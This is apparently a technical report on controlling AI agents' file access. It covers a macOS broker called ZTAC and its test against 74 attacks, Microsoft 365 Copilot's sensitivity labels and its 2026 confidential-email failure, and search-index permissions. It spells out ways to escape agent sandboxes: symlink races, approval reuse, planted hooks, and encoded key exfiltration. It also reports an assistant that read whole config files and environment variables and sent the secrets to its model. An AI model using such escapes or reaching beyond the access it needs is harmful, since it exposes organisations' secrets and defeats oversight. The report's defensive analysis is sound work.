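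A program that follows every link before it applies its rules can still open the wrong file. Following the links and opening the file are separate requests to the operating system, and the file system can change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the classic form, in which a program checks a path and then uses the same path to open the file. An attacker who swaps in a link between those two steps can make the program open a different file. The usual remedies are to stop relying on names that can change and to keep the check as close as possible to the use.

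Containers don't automatically avoid the problem, because the programs that set them up can have the same gap between check and use, as *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) documents. Rashidi's July survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on such races in agents. The first combined rewriting prompts, watching for changes in the data, and merging the check and the use into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

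### One request for a linked salaries.csv

ZTAC puts the agent in a "cell", a sandbox that blocks almost everything. The agent can load its own program, read its private signing key and connect to one socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. It can't open a network connection, start another program or read the files in its own project folder. It has to request all of these from the broker, a trusted program at the other end of the socket. Commey acknowledges that direct access to the project folder would be faster, but then the reads that the rules are meant to control wouldn't go through the broker.

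Suppose the project folder contains hr/salaries.csv and a symbolic link to it called notes/budget.csv. The company has added a rule that reading anything in hr requires approval. The agent, perhaps because of a planted instruction, asks to read notes/budget.csv. The broker handles the request in six stages:

1. It authenticates the request. The agent has signed it and added the time and a random number. The broker checks the signature, and it refuses a request that is more than 30 seconds old or that it has seen before. Any program running under the same user account can connect to the socket, so without this check another program could pose as the agent.
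2. It resolves the path. It follows the link, as the operating system would, and arrives at hr/salaries.csv. It confirms that this lies inside the project folder and has only one name, and it records the inode number.
3. It decides. It compares hr/salaries.csv, not notes/budget.csv, with the rules and ignores letter case. The first matching rule applies, so the request needs approval.
4. It holds the request and shows the reviewer what the agent would really do, which is to read hr/salaries.csv. The reviewer also sees the agent's stated reason, but that plays no part in the broker's own decision. If the reviewer agrees, the agent sends the request again with the approval's number, and the broker repeats the first three stages.
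5. It opens the file one step at a time: the project folder, then hr inside it, then salaries.csv inside that. If any step turns out to be a link, the read fails. The broker then compares the inode it has reached with the one it recorded, and it returns the contents only if they match.
6. It records the outcome in a signed log. It has already logged the authorisation before opening the file. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to the log is detectable.

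The fifth stage deals with the race. If someone replaces hr with a link after the second stage, the broker stops when it reaches that link. If someone replaces salaries.csv with a different file, the inode numbers differ and the read fails. The original link in notes doesn't stop the broker because it isn't part of the resolved path.

If hr were prohibited outright, the broker would refuse the request at the third stage. If hr were outside the project folder, the broker would refuse the request at the second stage, where it rejects any path that leads out of that folder.

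### Hard links and renaming

The second stage can't resolve a hard link, because both names are equally valid. The file system records how many names a file has, but the broker can't determine what the others are. The broker requires approval to read any file with more than one name, because one of the others might be in the hr directory.

Programs that the agent asks the broker to run, such as Python or git, open files without going back to the broker. Before starting a program, the broker therefore translates its path rules into a profile for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. The same policy then covers both the agent's direct requests and its programs. Seatbelt checks the path after symbolic links are resolved, so a symbolic link doesn't get around the rules, but it treats a hard link in notes as an ordinary file in notes.

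ZTAC's solution is crude. The broker searches the project folder and refuses to start any program if it finds a file with more than one name. This also blocks harmless cases, such as a repository cloned from another folder on the same computer, and the search slows as the folder grows.

A limit on reading a file also has to forbid renaming it. Otherwise, a Python script that may not read hr/salaries.csv could move the file to notes/budget.csv, where no rule applies, and read it there. macOS treats renaming or linking a file as a write, so in ZTAC's Seatbelt profile, every limit on reading a file also forbids writing to it. Handa reached the same conclusion about TOMOYO in 2008.

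Folders need their own protection because renaming hr changes the path of everything inside without touching any of the files. The profile stops programs from creating, renaming or removing any folder named in a restricting rule. Programs can't ask for approval, so the sandbox refuses whatever the broker would have held for a reviewer. They also can't start other programs, so a script can't leave one running to swap folders during a later request.

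### Approvals that stay with one file

Human approval makes the gap between check and use much longer, because the reviewer may take several minutes. An early version of ZTAC recorded which request the reviewer had approved, but not which file the request led to. The agent could therefore ask to read a link to a harmless test certificate, get approval, point the link at a file of passwords, and then use the approval to read the passwords.

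ZTAC now ties each approval to the agent's cell, the tool, the exact request and the resolved file. Each approval works once and expires after ten minutes. In the salaries.csv example, the broker resolves notes/budget.csv again when the agent presents the approval. If the link leads to a different file by then, the approval doesn't match.

A commit saves a set of changes to the project's version history. The agent could add another file to an approved commit after the review, so ZTAC also ties the approval to the current version, the branch and the list of changes waiting to be committed. Commey says this isn't enough for merges and some other operations on the version history, because they depend on things the approval doesn't record.

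The broker lets an agent read back what it wrote, even if a rule would normally require approval. For example, if the agent creates a test certificate, the file's name matches a rule about credentials. The broker stores a fingerprint of whatever the agent last wrote at each path, and the agent can read the file without approval as long as the contents still match. If a colleague replaces the test certificate with a real one, the fingerprint no longer matches and the rule applies again.

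This exception is a small provenance rule, because the data's origin determines who may read it. It covers only what the agent wrote through the broker, and the broker loses the fingerprints when it restarts.

### Files that other programs run later

An agent can do damage by writing a file that it cannot run itself. Code editors can run tasks from a settings file when the user opens a folder. Other coding agents run hooks from their project settings, and git runs programs named in a repository's configuration. All of these run outside the agent's sandbox, often with the developer's full permissions. The firm Pillar Security published seven sandbox escapes in 2026. According to Commey, in most of them the agent left a file in the project folder and a tool outside the sandbox later ran it, without the sandbox itself being broken.

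A file's name can decide what another program does with it, as in Handa's point about the web server. But some tools identify a folder by its contents instead of its name. Git accepts a folder with any name as a repository if it contains three particular items, so a rule that protects only folders called ".git" leaves repositories with other names unprotected. Editors similarly recognise a Python virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of Python, by its files.

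ZTAC's rules therefore name the file that gives such a folder its function. The agent needs approval to write that file anywhere in the project, and the same applies to editor tasks, hooks and scripts. Only git may change the ordinary .git folder.

This list needs the same upkeep as Roy's deny list, because a new tool may run a kind of file that isn't on it. No list can cover the files the agent legitimately edits, such as tests and build recipes. The developer will eventually run those files, and only someone who reads the changes can judge whether they are safe.

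### Results against 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC on a Mac with a small Python project that contained a file of passwords. There was also a private key elsewhere on the disk and a second agent with its own folder. The secrets were unique strings, so a test program could check whether one had leaked without relying on the broker's reply. Other checks looked for changed files, unauthorised commits and planted programs that had run.

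The 74 attacks came from scripts, not from a model. Commey assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, so the results measure how well the limits hold, not how often an attacker can take over an agent.

Commey compared ZTAC with two simpler defences modelled on current products. The first was an allowlist that checked the text of paths and commands and the names of network hosts. The second added a sandbox in which commands could read anything on the disk but could write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and had no network access. With no defence, all 74 attacks succeeded.

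| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded with allowlist | Succeeded with allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded with ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
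| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The file-system attacks show most clearly what resolving the path adds. The allowlist stopped four of the 15 attacks, and all four used a path that visibly led out of the project folder. The command sandbox stopped another four, in which git would have run a planted program. The remaining seven got past both defences. Three of them used symbolic links to reach outside the project folder, and the other four read the password file, either directly, through a symbolic link, through a hard link or with different capital letters in the path. ZTAC blocked the three that reached outside the folder and held the four password-file reads for review.

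A reviewer can still approve a held request. The simulated reviewer took no action on the 14 held requests, but a real one might approve them out of tiredness or because the agent's explanation was convincing. ZTAC helps the reviewer judge correctly by showing the real file, so if an innocently named link points to the password file, the reviewer sees a request to read the password file. Commey did not test how well people judge such requests.

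Two attacks succeeded in sending a secret key to a permitted network address. One encoded the key, and the other split it in two. The broker scans outgoing data for secrets, but its patterns matched neither version. Commey had expected this and included both attacks to show the limit of the method.

Commey also removed parts of ZTAC to see which attacks each part stops. When the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, five more attacks succeeded. Without the approval step, 18 more did. The folder-swapping race attack succeeded in all ten trials when Commey removed both the step-by-step opening and the ban on starting other programs, but it always failed when either one remained.

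The suite also reproduced ten incidents that security researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026, affecting products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All ten succeeded against the allowlist alone, and six succeeded when the sandbox was added. ZTAC blocked seven and held three.

### How fair the comparison is

Part of the gap between ZTAC and the two simpler defences comes from the test's design. The simpler defences have no signed requests or approval step, so they automatically fail all 11 attacks on those features. The gap is still large without those attacks. Of the other 63, the allowlist fails to stop 55 and the version with the sandbox fails to stop 45, while ZTAC still fails to stop two.

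The command sandbox in the test also doesn't enforce the path rules, whereas Claude Code's sandbox does. A carefully configured copy of Claude Code would probably stop some of the attacks that succeeded in the test. Commey modelled current products instead of running them, so the figure of 56 is weak evidence about any particular product.

A more basic limitation is that Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks. Building the suite and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, which Commey fixed before the final test. The figure of 2 in 74 therefore comes from testing ZTAC after every known flaw that could be fixed within its design had been fixed, and an independent attacker might find others.

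Seven of the eight flaws were gaps between a name and the object it referred to, the kind of mistake ZTAC is designed to prevent. Five of them led to the current rules on approvals, commits, folder swaps, folder renaming and hard links, described above. In the sixth, the agent could create a new editor-settings folder with unusual capital letters in its name, which matched no rule even though the editor would still open the folder. In the seventh, the broker copied a file name into a sandbox profile without marking it as plain text, so part of the name acted as a rule and widened the sandbox. The eighth flaw was an ordinary bug that broke one git command.

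These flaws support ZTAC's principle, but they are also a reason for caution about its implementation. The developer was looking for exactly this mistake and still made it seven times in about 3,200 lines of code. Commey reports that each extension of the test suite found new aliases.

### What the agent can still do

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests and committing changes, and prompted for approval eight times. The three failures were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment and reading a protected settings file through Python. Both simpler defences completed all 46.

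ZTAC did worse on longer jobs, finishing four of seven workflows. It failed on a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a form of commit that it doesn't support. The build is the most serious failure, because many projects can't compile without starting several programs. Commey calls the ban on new processes blunt. Relaxing it would require a guarantee that every program ends when its request does. Linux can provide that guarantee, though not through the usual method of grouping processes.

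Roy's flow solver would run into this ban. ZTAC's path rules also apply to every program the broker starts, so they don't distinguish the compiler from the agent either.

The delay is small by comparison. The simplest request takes 4 milliseconds, and a short Python program takes 26 milliseconds instead of 8. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program in one agent's session holds up every other session that shares the broker.

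Commey tested ZTAC with scripted requests and has not connected it to an existing agent. Connecting it would require replacing the agent's tools with calls to the broker.

### Why Linux is harder

ZTAC runs only on macOS. Its cell would be fairly easy to build on Linux, but the sandbox for programs would not, because of a difference between Seatbelt and Landlock. Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts, without an administrator's help.

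A Landlock rule names a folder or file and lists what a program may do there. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a set of rules grants access to a file if any rule along the file's path grants it. Permission to read the project folder therefore includes its hr subfolder, and no other rule in the set can remove that access. The user could instead allow every other subfolder separately, but then each new subfolder would be inaccessible until somebody added a rule for it.

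Landlock handles renaming better. By default, it blocks moving or linking a file from one folder to another. Even when the rules permit such a move, the file can't gain rights that it lacked in its old folder. A program therefore can't make salaries.csv readable by moving it to notes.

Landlock may add the missing exception later. In May, Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* proposed an option to stop a folder from inheriting the permissions of the folders above it. The option would also prevent a program from renaming or removing the protected folder or any folder above it. Otherwise, the program could move the folder before exiting, and the next sandbox would apply its rules to the wrong place. The kernel's documentation from October doesn't include this option.

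Even with the change, a Linux version would need another mechanism, because many of ZTAC's rules are patterns, such as any file called ".env" anywhere in the project, and a Landlock rule attaches to a file or folder that already exists. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the project folder that leaves out the protected files, or having a supervising program make some decisions while the other programs run.

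### A copy is a new file

ZTAC identifies salaries.csv by its location when a request arrives. The broker uses the inode number only to make sure it opens the file it has just checked. It keeps no permanent list of protected inodes, and by default it allows access to any path that no rule mentions.

ZTAC stops the agent from evading a rule by renaming a file, but it doesn't track files that someone else moves without going through ZTAC. If a colleague moves salaries.csv from hr to notes this way, the agent's next request resolves to notes/salaries.csv and the broker allows it. SELinux would still protect the file.

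A permanent list of inodes would solve that problem but wouldn't help with copies. If the colleague copies salaries.csv to notes/budget.csv, the copy has its own inode and a single name, so resolving its path leads only to notes/budget.csv. Every check succeeds, and the broker correctly opens the file the agent asked for. The copy contains the same salary figures, but ZTAC's rules don't depend on a file's contents.

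The broker keeps fingerprints of the agent's own files. A partial remedy would be to store fingerprints of the protected files too and look for matches elsewhere. This would find exact copies, but a fingerprint changes completely if someone deletes one row or saves the table in another format.

The agent can make a copy too, once it has permission to read the original. After the head of HR approves the read, the figures are in the agent's context, and the agent can write them to a new file in notes without further approval. Any program it starts can then read that file, and the agent can send the figures to any network address its rules permit.

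Commey names two ways to prevent such a leak. A system can track information from the sensitive read to the outgoing request, which ZTAC doesn't do. Or the operator can make sure that no agent has both sensitive data and a way to send it out, for instance by withholding the network tool from an agent that works with salaries. That separation is incomplete if the model runs on another company's servers, because the agent has to send its context there.

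## Sensitivity labels: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential-email failure of 2026

ZTAC doesn't recognise a copy of a protected file, but a label saved inside the file, such as a Microsoft sensitivity label, is copied with it. Organisations can use these labels to keep confidential material out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's files and emails, and drafts documents in the Office programs. In early 2026, Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential despite a policy prohibiting this.

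### How a file gets its label

An organisation draws up its own list of labels, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, and ranks them by priority. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a file or email can carry only one label at a time. The user can pick the label, or a policy can put a default label on anything unlabelled. An administrator can require users to choose a label before they save a file or send an email in Office. Software can also look for sensitive content, such as card numbers, and apply or suggest a label.

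Office saves the label as plain text in the file's metadata, the descriptive fields stored with its contents. A copy of the file therefore keeps the label, unlike an ordinary copy under SELinux. Other companies can design their programs to read Microsoft's label and act on it. Their programs can also write to the label, so anyone who can edit an unencrypted file can probably change its label.

The administrator decides whether each label encrypts files. Without encryption, a Confidential label restricts only the programs that check for it, so a coding agent on the user's laptop could still read the file. With encryption, a program needs permission to decrypt the file, and each person gets a set of usage rights, such as viewing, printing or copying.

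### What Copilot checks before it uses a file

Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so it can't show users files they couldn't open themselves. But when the head of HR uses Copilot, these permissions don't keep it out of any of her department's files, because she can open them all. Microsoft offers two controls that restrict Copilot further.

The first uses the rights attached to encrypted content. Copilot needs both VIEW and EXTRACT, which Office presents as permission to copy. According to Microsoft, if a user has only VIEW, Copilot may link to the file but won't summarise it, and the user can't use Copilot in a program where the file is open. Encryption alone doesn't block Copilot, because the default permission level, Editor, includes EXTRACT. Whoever encrypts content also keeps every right to it, so Copilot can always use it on that person's behalf.

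The second control is data loss prevention (DLP), software that looks for sensitive data and stops people or programs from sending or processing it. It also works on labels without encryption. The administrator writes a rule with a condition, such as "the item is labelled Confidential", and an action that stops Copilot from processing the item. Microsoft warns that Copilot may still list the item among its sources, which matters if the title reveals sensitive information. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

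Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a small test of such a rule. Copilot Chat found all the test documents until the tester applied labels that the rule covered. After that, it found only the document without one. According to Bertram's *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (2026), the rule requires either a premium licence, such as Microsoft 365 E5, or the cheaper E3 licence with an add-on.

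### Following salaries.csv

The example file is a .csv, which has nowhere to store a label, and .csv isn't on Microsoft's list of file types that can be labelled without encryption. A label that encrypts can protect almost any file, but it puts a .csv file in an encrypted wrapper with the ending .pfile, which people need a special viewer to open. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Expands Sensitivity Labels to OneNote and Video Files* (2026) adds that SharePoint, Microsoft's online file store, can't decrypt these wrappers, so the company's DLP tools can't inspect the contents. On a Microsoft Learn forum, an administrator with many unlabelled .csv files asked how to solve the problem. One reply pointed out that automatic labelling in SharePoint supports only a short list of file types, such as .docx and .xlsx.

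The practical answer is to save the data as an Excel file, salaries.xlsx, and label that. Suppose it carries a Confidential label without encryption.

| What happens to salaries.xlsx | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| Someone moves it to another folder | It stays |
| Someone copies the file | The copy has it too |
| Someone pastes three rows into a project plan | It doesn't follow the text, and the plan keeps its own label |
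| Someone exports it from Excel as a PDF | It stays |
| Someone prints it to a PDF | It may be lost |
| Someone saves it as a .csv file | It is lost |
| Copilot writes a new document from it | The new document inherits it |
| Copilot answers a question from it in chat | Copilot displays it beside the answer, but the text doesn't carry it |

This kind of label works best when someone moves or copies a file, but large encrypted files are an exception. Microsoft says that SharePoint can no longer process an encrypted Office file of more than 12 MB, or display its label, after someone moves or copies it to a different SharePoint site. A labelled file keeps its label inside a .zip archive, but a SharePoint search by label won't find it there, and a label on the archive doesn't extend to the files inside.

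Pasting is the most serious gap in the table, but encryption narrows it. If the user lacks the right to copy, Office blocks the clipboard, though Office in a web browser doesn't prevent screenshots.

Microsoft's *Manage sensitivity labels in Office apps* says that "Save As" and "Export" keep a file's label when converting it to PDF, while printing to PDF can bypass the label. SharePoint ignores labels on PDFs until an administrator turns on support for them.

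### When Copilot's own output inherits a label

When Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook creates content from a labelled file, the new content takes the file's label and protection settings. If there are several source files, it takes the label with the highest priority. The inherited label replaces a lower-priority label on the destination file, even one that a person chose, but never a higher-priority one. The user can change the inherited label afterwards, or remove it if the company doesn't require a label.

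Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates from a conversation have automatically inherited a label, which Microsoft's release notes say they didn't do before. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested the new behaviour with an invented company acquisition. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation based on Highly Confidential material into a Word report, and the report was labelled Highly Confidential. Kusenberg warns against relying on Copilot's statement that it kept the classification, since a model generated that statement. The label that Word displays when it opens the file shows whether the classification was kept.

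If Copilot is adding text to an existing document and can't apply the inherited label, perhaps because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text. If it can't apply the label to a new file it is generating, it notifies the user, who should fix the label before sharing the file. Withholding the text is safer because it doesn't depend on the user reading a notification.

Inheritance is a simple provenance rule, because the output takes its label from its sources and not from a check of its own text. The rule is coarse, so a lunch invitation that takes one harmless date from a Highly Confidential plan also becomes Highly Confidential. Research systems try to track labels more precisely through the model's reasoning.

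### Confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled Confidential despite a DLP policy that excluded them. Microsoft tracked the problem as CW1226324. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

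Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. On 10 February it said the fix was still spreading across its servers and that it expected to finish by its next update on the 24th. The article describes a test of Copilot using a message about an invented "Project Bunny", which was labelled Confidential and sent. Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the contents. The fix had already reached the tester's organisation, so the test confirms the repair without reproducing the failure.

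Microsoft didn't disclose how many organisations the failure affected, according to Fox News. The advisory also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. According to TahawulTech (2026), the NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot processed stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed. It was unclear from the advisory whether the error had always been there or had arrived with an update.

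TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) suggests that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in the Sent Items folder, including the messages from other people that the user was answering.

### Whom the label was meant to restrict

In a statement reproduced in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said in its defence that the failure "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact. It conceded that Copilot is supposed to exclude protected content and hadn't done so.

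TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts the first claim as true but considers it irrelevant. The companies had barred the assistant from processing users' confidential emails, and it processed them anyway. Whether the users were allowed to read their own emails wasn't in question.

TechRepublic's argument is stronger than Microsoft's. Copilot can only reach emails that its user can open, so a rule excluding labelled emails matters only for those emails, and the user's own access is not a sufficient defence. The access limits did reduce the harm, since no employee learned a colleague's secrets directly from the failure. But a summary can end up in a document or a reply to somebody else, and the user may not notice that a sentence in it came from a confidential draft.

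The failure was worse because it affected Sent Items and Drafts, which hold messages the user wrote. If she applied a label that encrypted a message, she kept the EXTRACT right, so Copilot's check of usage rights would have allowed Copilot to use it. For ordinary label encryption, the DLP rule that failed was therefore the only one of the two controls that could stop Copilot from using these emails.

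### The policy and what the software allowed

The labels stayed on the messages and the administrators' rules specified them correctly, but the software that should have applied the rules failed. Zhou and Zhang state a condition for this kind of fault.

They explain it with a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the permitted text and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service can check this credential perfectly and still deliver the summary to Bob. To rule this out, they require that

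$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy and $M(P)$ is everything that implements it, such as credentials and enforcement rules. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is the set of effects this implementation allows. The function $\alpha$ restates those effects in the policy's terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition is that the implementation allows only effects the policy permits. An implementation that blocks too much still meets this condition, but it also prevents some useful work.

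In the Copilot case, $P$ forbids Copilot from processing emails labelled Confidential. $M(P)$ includes the DLP rule and the code that should apply it. That code allowed Copilot to summarise a message in Sent Items, and $\alpha$ maps this action to "Copilot processes an email labelled Confidential". $P$ forbids this, so the implementation broke the condition. An administrator who reviewed only the policy would have found nothing wrong.

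Zhou and Zhang explain that a program can check the condition if the policy and the effects are written in a simple enough logical language, $\alpha$ covers every resource a call might reach, and nothing bypasses the controls. Copilot's customers can't do this without access to its code, but they can test samples by putting a labelled message in every mail folder and asking Copilot about each one. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft should have caught the Sent Items error with an easy test of this kind.

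The condition also depends on what the company thinks it approved. According to Microsoft's April documentation, the DLP rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. A Copilot summary of a confidential email from 2024 is therefore allowed if the company approved the rule with these exceptions. But if its managers approved the sentence "Copilot doesn't read confidential emails", the summary violates their policy even though the software works as documented.

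### What Microsoft has changed since

Apart from the fix itself, Microsoft's changes mostly extend label rules to more files. The most important one closed a gap that resembles the path problems in coding agents. Until the spring of 2026, a DLP rule protected a labelled file from Copilot only if the file was in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for personal work files. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the service that enforced the rule used the file's web address to look up the label online instead of reading it from the file. A file on a laptop has no such address, so Copilot could process a labelled spreadsheet on the user's own disk.

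Word, Excel and PowerPoint now read the label themselves and pass it to the service, so the rule applies wherever the file is stored. The rollout began in April, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as launched by 17 July. Microsoft attributed the change to customer feedback, not to the email failure.

Users also get clearer explanations. In Office 365 for IT Pros' 2025 test, Copilot gave no hint that it had left anything out. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a standard message for cases where a DLP policy withholds content. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that companies can now add a link to their own rules. These messages make it easier to notice a rule that blocks too much. They don't help with a failure like CW1226324, because no message appears when no rule takes effect.

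### Files with no label or the wrong one

Bertram warns administrators that a label-based DLP rule can't protect a library of unlabelled files, however sensitive the contents, because it has nothing to match. A company that starts labelling today still has years of older files, and turning on labels in SharePoint doesn't label them. If people labelled files before the company turned the feature on, SharePoint doesn't recognise those labels until someone downloads the files and uploads them again.

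Labelling a folder or site doesn't solve this. Microsoft lets administrators label a whole SharePoint site or a team in its chat program, Teams, but this label controls settings such as guest access and sharing, and the files inside don't inherit it. An employee who sees "Confidential" at the top of a site could easily assume that the DLP rule covers every file in it.

Default and mandatory labels increase the number of labelled files, but Microsoft warns that both can produce inaccurate labels if users have no training. If the default is General, a new payroll file is labelled General until someone changes the label. A user who has to pick a label before saving may choose whichever one causes the least trouble. Microsoft says labelling works noticeably less well when users have more than five main labels. By default, users have to give a reason for lowering a label, but only once per session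 in the Office programs.

Automatic labelling avoids some of these mistakes, but it relies on content rules, so it makes the same errors they do. Microsoft now plans to apply such rules to Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that the new control would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's tools have already classified their contents as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft estimates a January 2027 release.

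### One label, different products

A label protects a file only in products that check it, and not all of Microsoft's own products do. Microsoft's documentation from April lists several exceptions.

| Where the labelled content is | What happens |
|---|---|
| A file that the user uploads in a prompt | The DLP rule doesn't scan it |
| A meeting or channel chat in Teams | Copilot doesn't recognise the label |
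| Data from a plug-in or outside connection, such as Power BI reports | Copilot Chat recognises neither the label nor the encryption |
| An encrypted document open in the Edge browser | Copilot can use it without the EXTRACT right, unless the company uses DLP in Edge |
| A file that Channel Agent uses in Teams | The DLP label rule doesn't apply |

Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel, checks whether the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but not whether everyone else in the channel does. If the head of HR asks it about salaries.xlsx, people who can't open the file may read the answer. Microsoft's defence in February, that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see, wouldn't apply in that case. Microsoft warns the person who asks, and administrators can turn the agent off.

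A setting on the label itself is limited in the same way. It stops Office programs from sending a labelled file's contents to Microsoft for analysis, which also disables Copilot in those programs. In October, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that the setting now covers every feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Bertram quotes Microsoft's warning that the same content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. He also cites a test by the website Practical 365, in which Copilot Chat could cite a labelled document but couldn't summarise it. Bertram thinks this result agrees with Microsoft's warning, but it suggests a stricter block than Microsoft describes. A company that depends on this setting should run its own test.

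Copilot Cowork seems more consistent with the rest of the range. Microsoft says Cowork checks the usage rights on encrypted content and passes labels on to new files.

### Permissions copied into a search index

An agent that answers questions about thousands of documents can't open them all for every question, so it usually searches an index, which stores their text in a form that is quick to search. The index is a second copy of the data, so it needs its own access check.

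Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service that developers use to build such indexes, can copy each document's permissions and label along with its text. Microsoft describes how this works, in a version that was still in preview:

1. A program called an indexer reads the documents and stores their text, their labels and the lists of people who may open them.
2. When an agent sends a query, it includes proof of the user's identity.
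3. The service compares that identity with the stored permissions. For labels, it also consults the company's current policies.
4. It removes any document that the user may not see and returns the rest.

The check runs on every query, but it uses permissions from the last synchronisation. Suppose the indexer reads salaries.xlsx on Monday, when an outside consultant has access. On Tuesday the head of HR removes his access. He immediately loses access to the file in SharePoint, but his agent can still find the salary figures through the index until somebody updates the stored permissions. Microsoft promises that search results match SharePoint's permissions only after synchronisation, and later permission changes need a separate update process.

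The index's copy of the label can go out of date too. If someone raises the file from General to Confidential on Tuesday, the index still holds the label it copied on Monday. Microsoft advises companies to label documents before indexing them, which avoids this for new files but not for files whose label changes later.

The delay may also keep a new employee from finding documents she is now allowed to read, which is inconvenient but not a security risk. To close the security gap, a developer could check permissions in SharePoint for each result before passing it to the agent. This would slow down every search, but it might be worthwhile for payroll data.

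Zhou and Zhang discuss the same problem for results an agent has stored. Removing someone's access to a source stops them from reading it in future, but the stored copy needs separate controls. Nothing can recall information that has already reached a recipient.

### Filtering by label and folder together

Labels miss the files that nobody labelled, and folder rules miss the files that somebody moved. A gateway between the agent and the file store can check both. Identos' *File Access Control* documents one for Google Drive, Google's document programs and the wiki software Confluence. For each file, the gateway collects its labels, its folder, its shared drive and its own identifier, and then applies three rules in order:

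1. If any of these is on the blocked list, the gateway refuses.
2. If the administrator has set up an approved list and none of these is on it, the gateway refuses.
3. Otherwise, it allows the request.

Suppose the company blocks both the HR folder and any file labelled Confidential. The gateway then blocks an unlabelled salaries.csv in the HR folder and a Confidential spreadsheet stored elsewhere. It allows a file only if the file is outside the HR folder and isn't labelled Confidential. With an approved list, even that file is blocked unless somebody has approved its label or its folder. By contrast, a Copilot rule that excludes Confidential files lets unlabelled files through.

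The gateway also refuses a request when it can't get the information it needs, for instance when Google doesn't respond to its query about a file's label. By contrast, Copilot's old lookup by web address found no label for files on a laptop, and Copilot was allowed to proceed. However, the gateway doesn't check any type of resource that the administrator forgot to put under the control.

The folder check covers only the files directly inside a folder. If HR keeps its payroll files in a subfolder, blocking the main folder doesn't protect them. Identos recommends putting material that needs a common rule in its own shared drive, because every file there is listed under the same drive, even in nested subfolders. An administrator also can't require a file to have both an approved label and an approved folder, because either one is enough to allow access. A mistaken "approved for AI" label therefore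 exposes a file unless it is in a blocked location.

Copilot and the gateway use different methods to label the files an agent creates. Under an approved list, an agent couldn't read a file it had just written if the file had no label, so the gateway can apply a default label to everything the agent creates, regardless of the sources. If the head of HR pastes salary figures into her prompt and asks for a report, the gateway may label the report as available to AI. Copilot's label inheritance might not prevent this either, because pasted text has no label to pass on.

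Microsoft's customers can also combine labels with locations. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends using the DLP rule together with a SharePoint feature that hides whole sites from Copilot. Neither this combination nor the gateway detects three rows copied from salaries.xlsx into a project plan that has an ordinary label and is stored in an ordinary folder.

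## Rules on content: how well secret scanners recognise altered data

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security vendor NordLayer in which a coding assistant needed one access token but read the entire configuration file containing it, in ten separate sessions. A configuration file holds a program's settings, usually with one name and value per line. The other lines included production passwords and tokens for an HR system, and the assistant sent them all to its model. Part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission, which is weak unless logs confirm it.

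A path rule could only have allowed or refused the whole file. A content rule can work line by line, so it could pass the line with the required token and mask the rest. But that token looks just as secret to a scanner as the other tokens, so somebody has to specify which one the task needs.

Udinmwen also describes a code review in which an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and instead collected all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. A path rule doesn't normally cover these variables, because programs hold them in memory. A content rule can still check the output of the agent's command.

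### Five ways to recognise sensitive text

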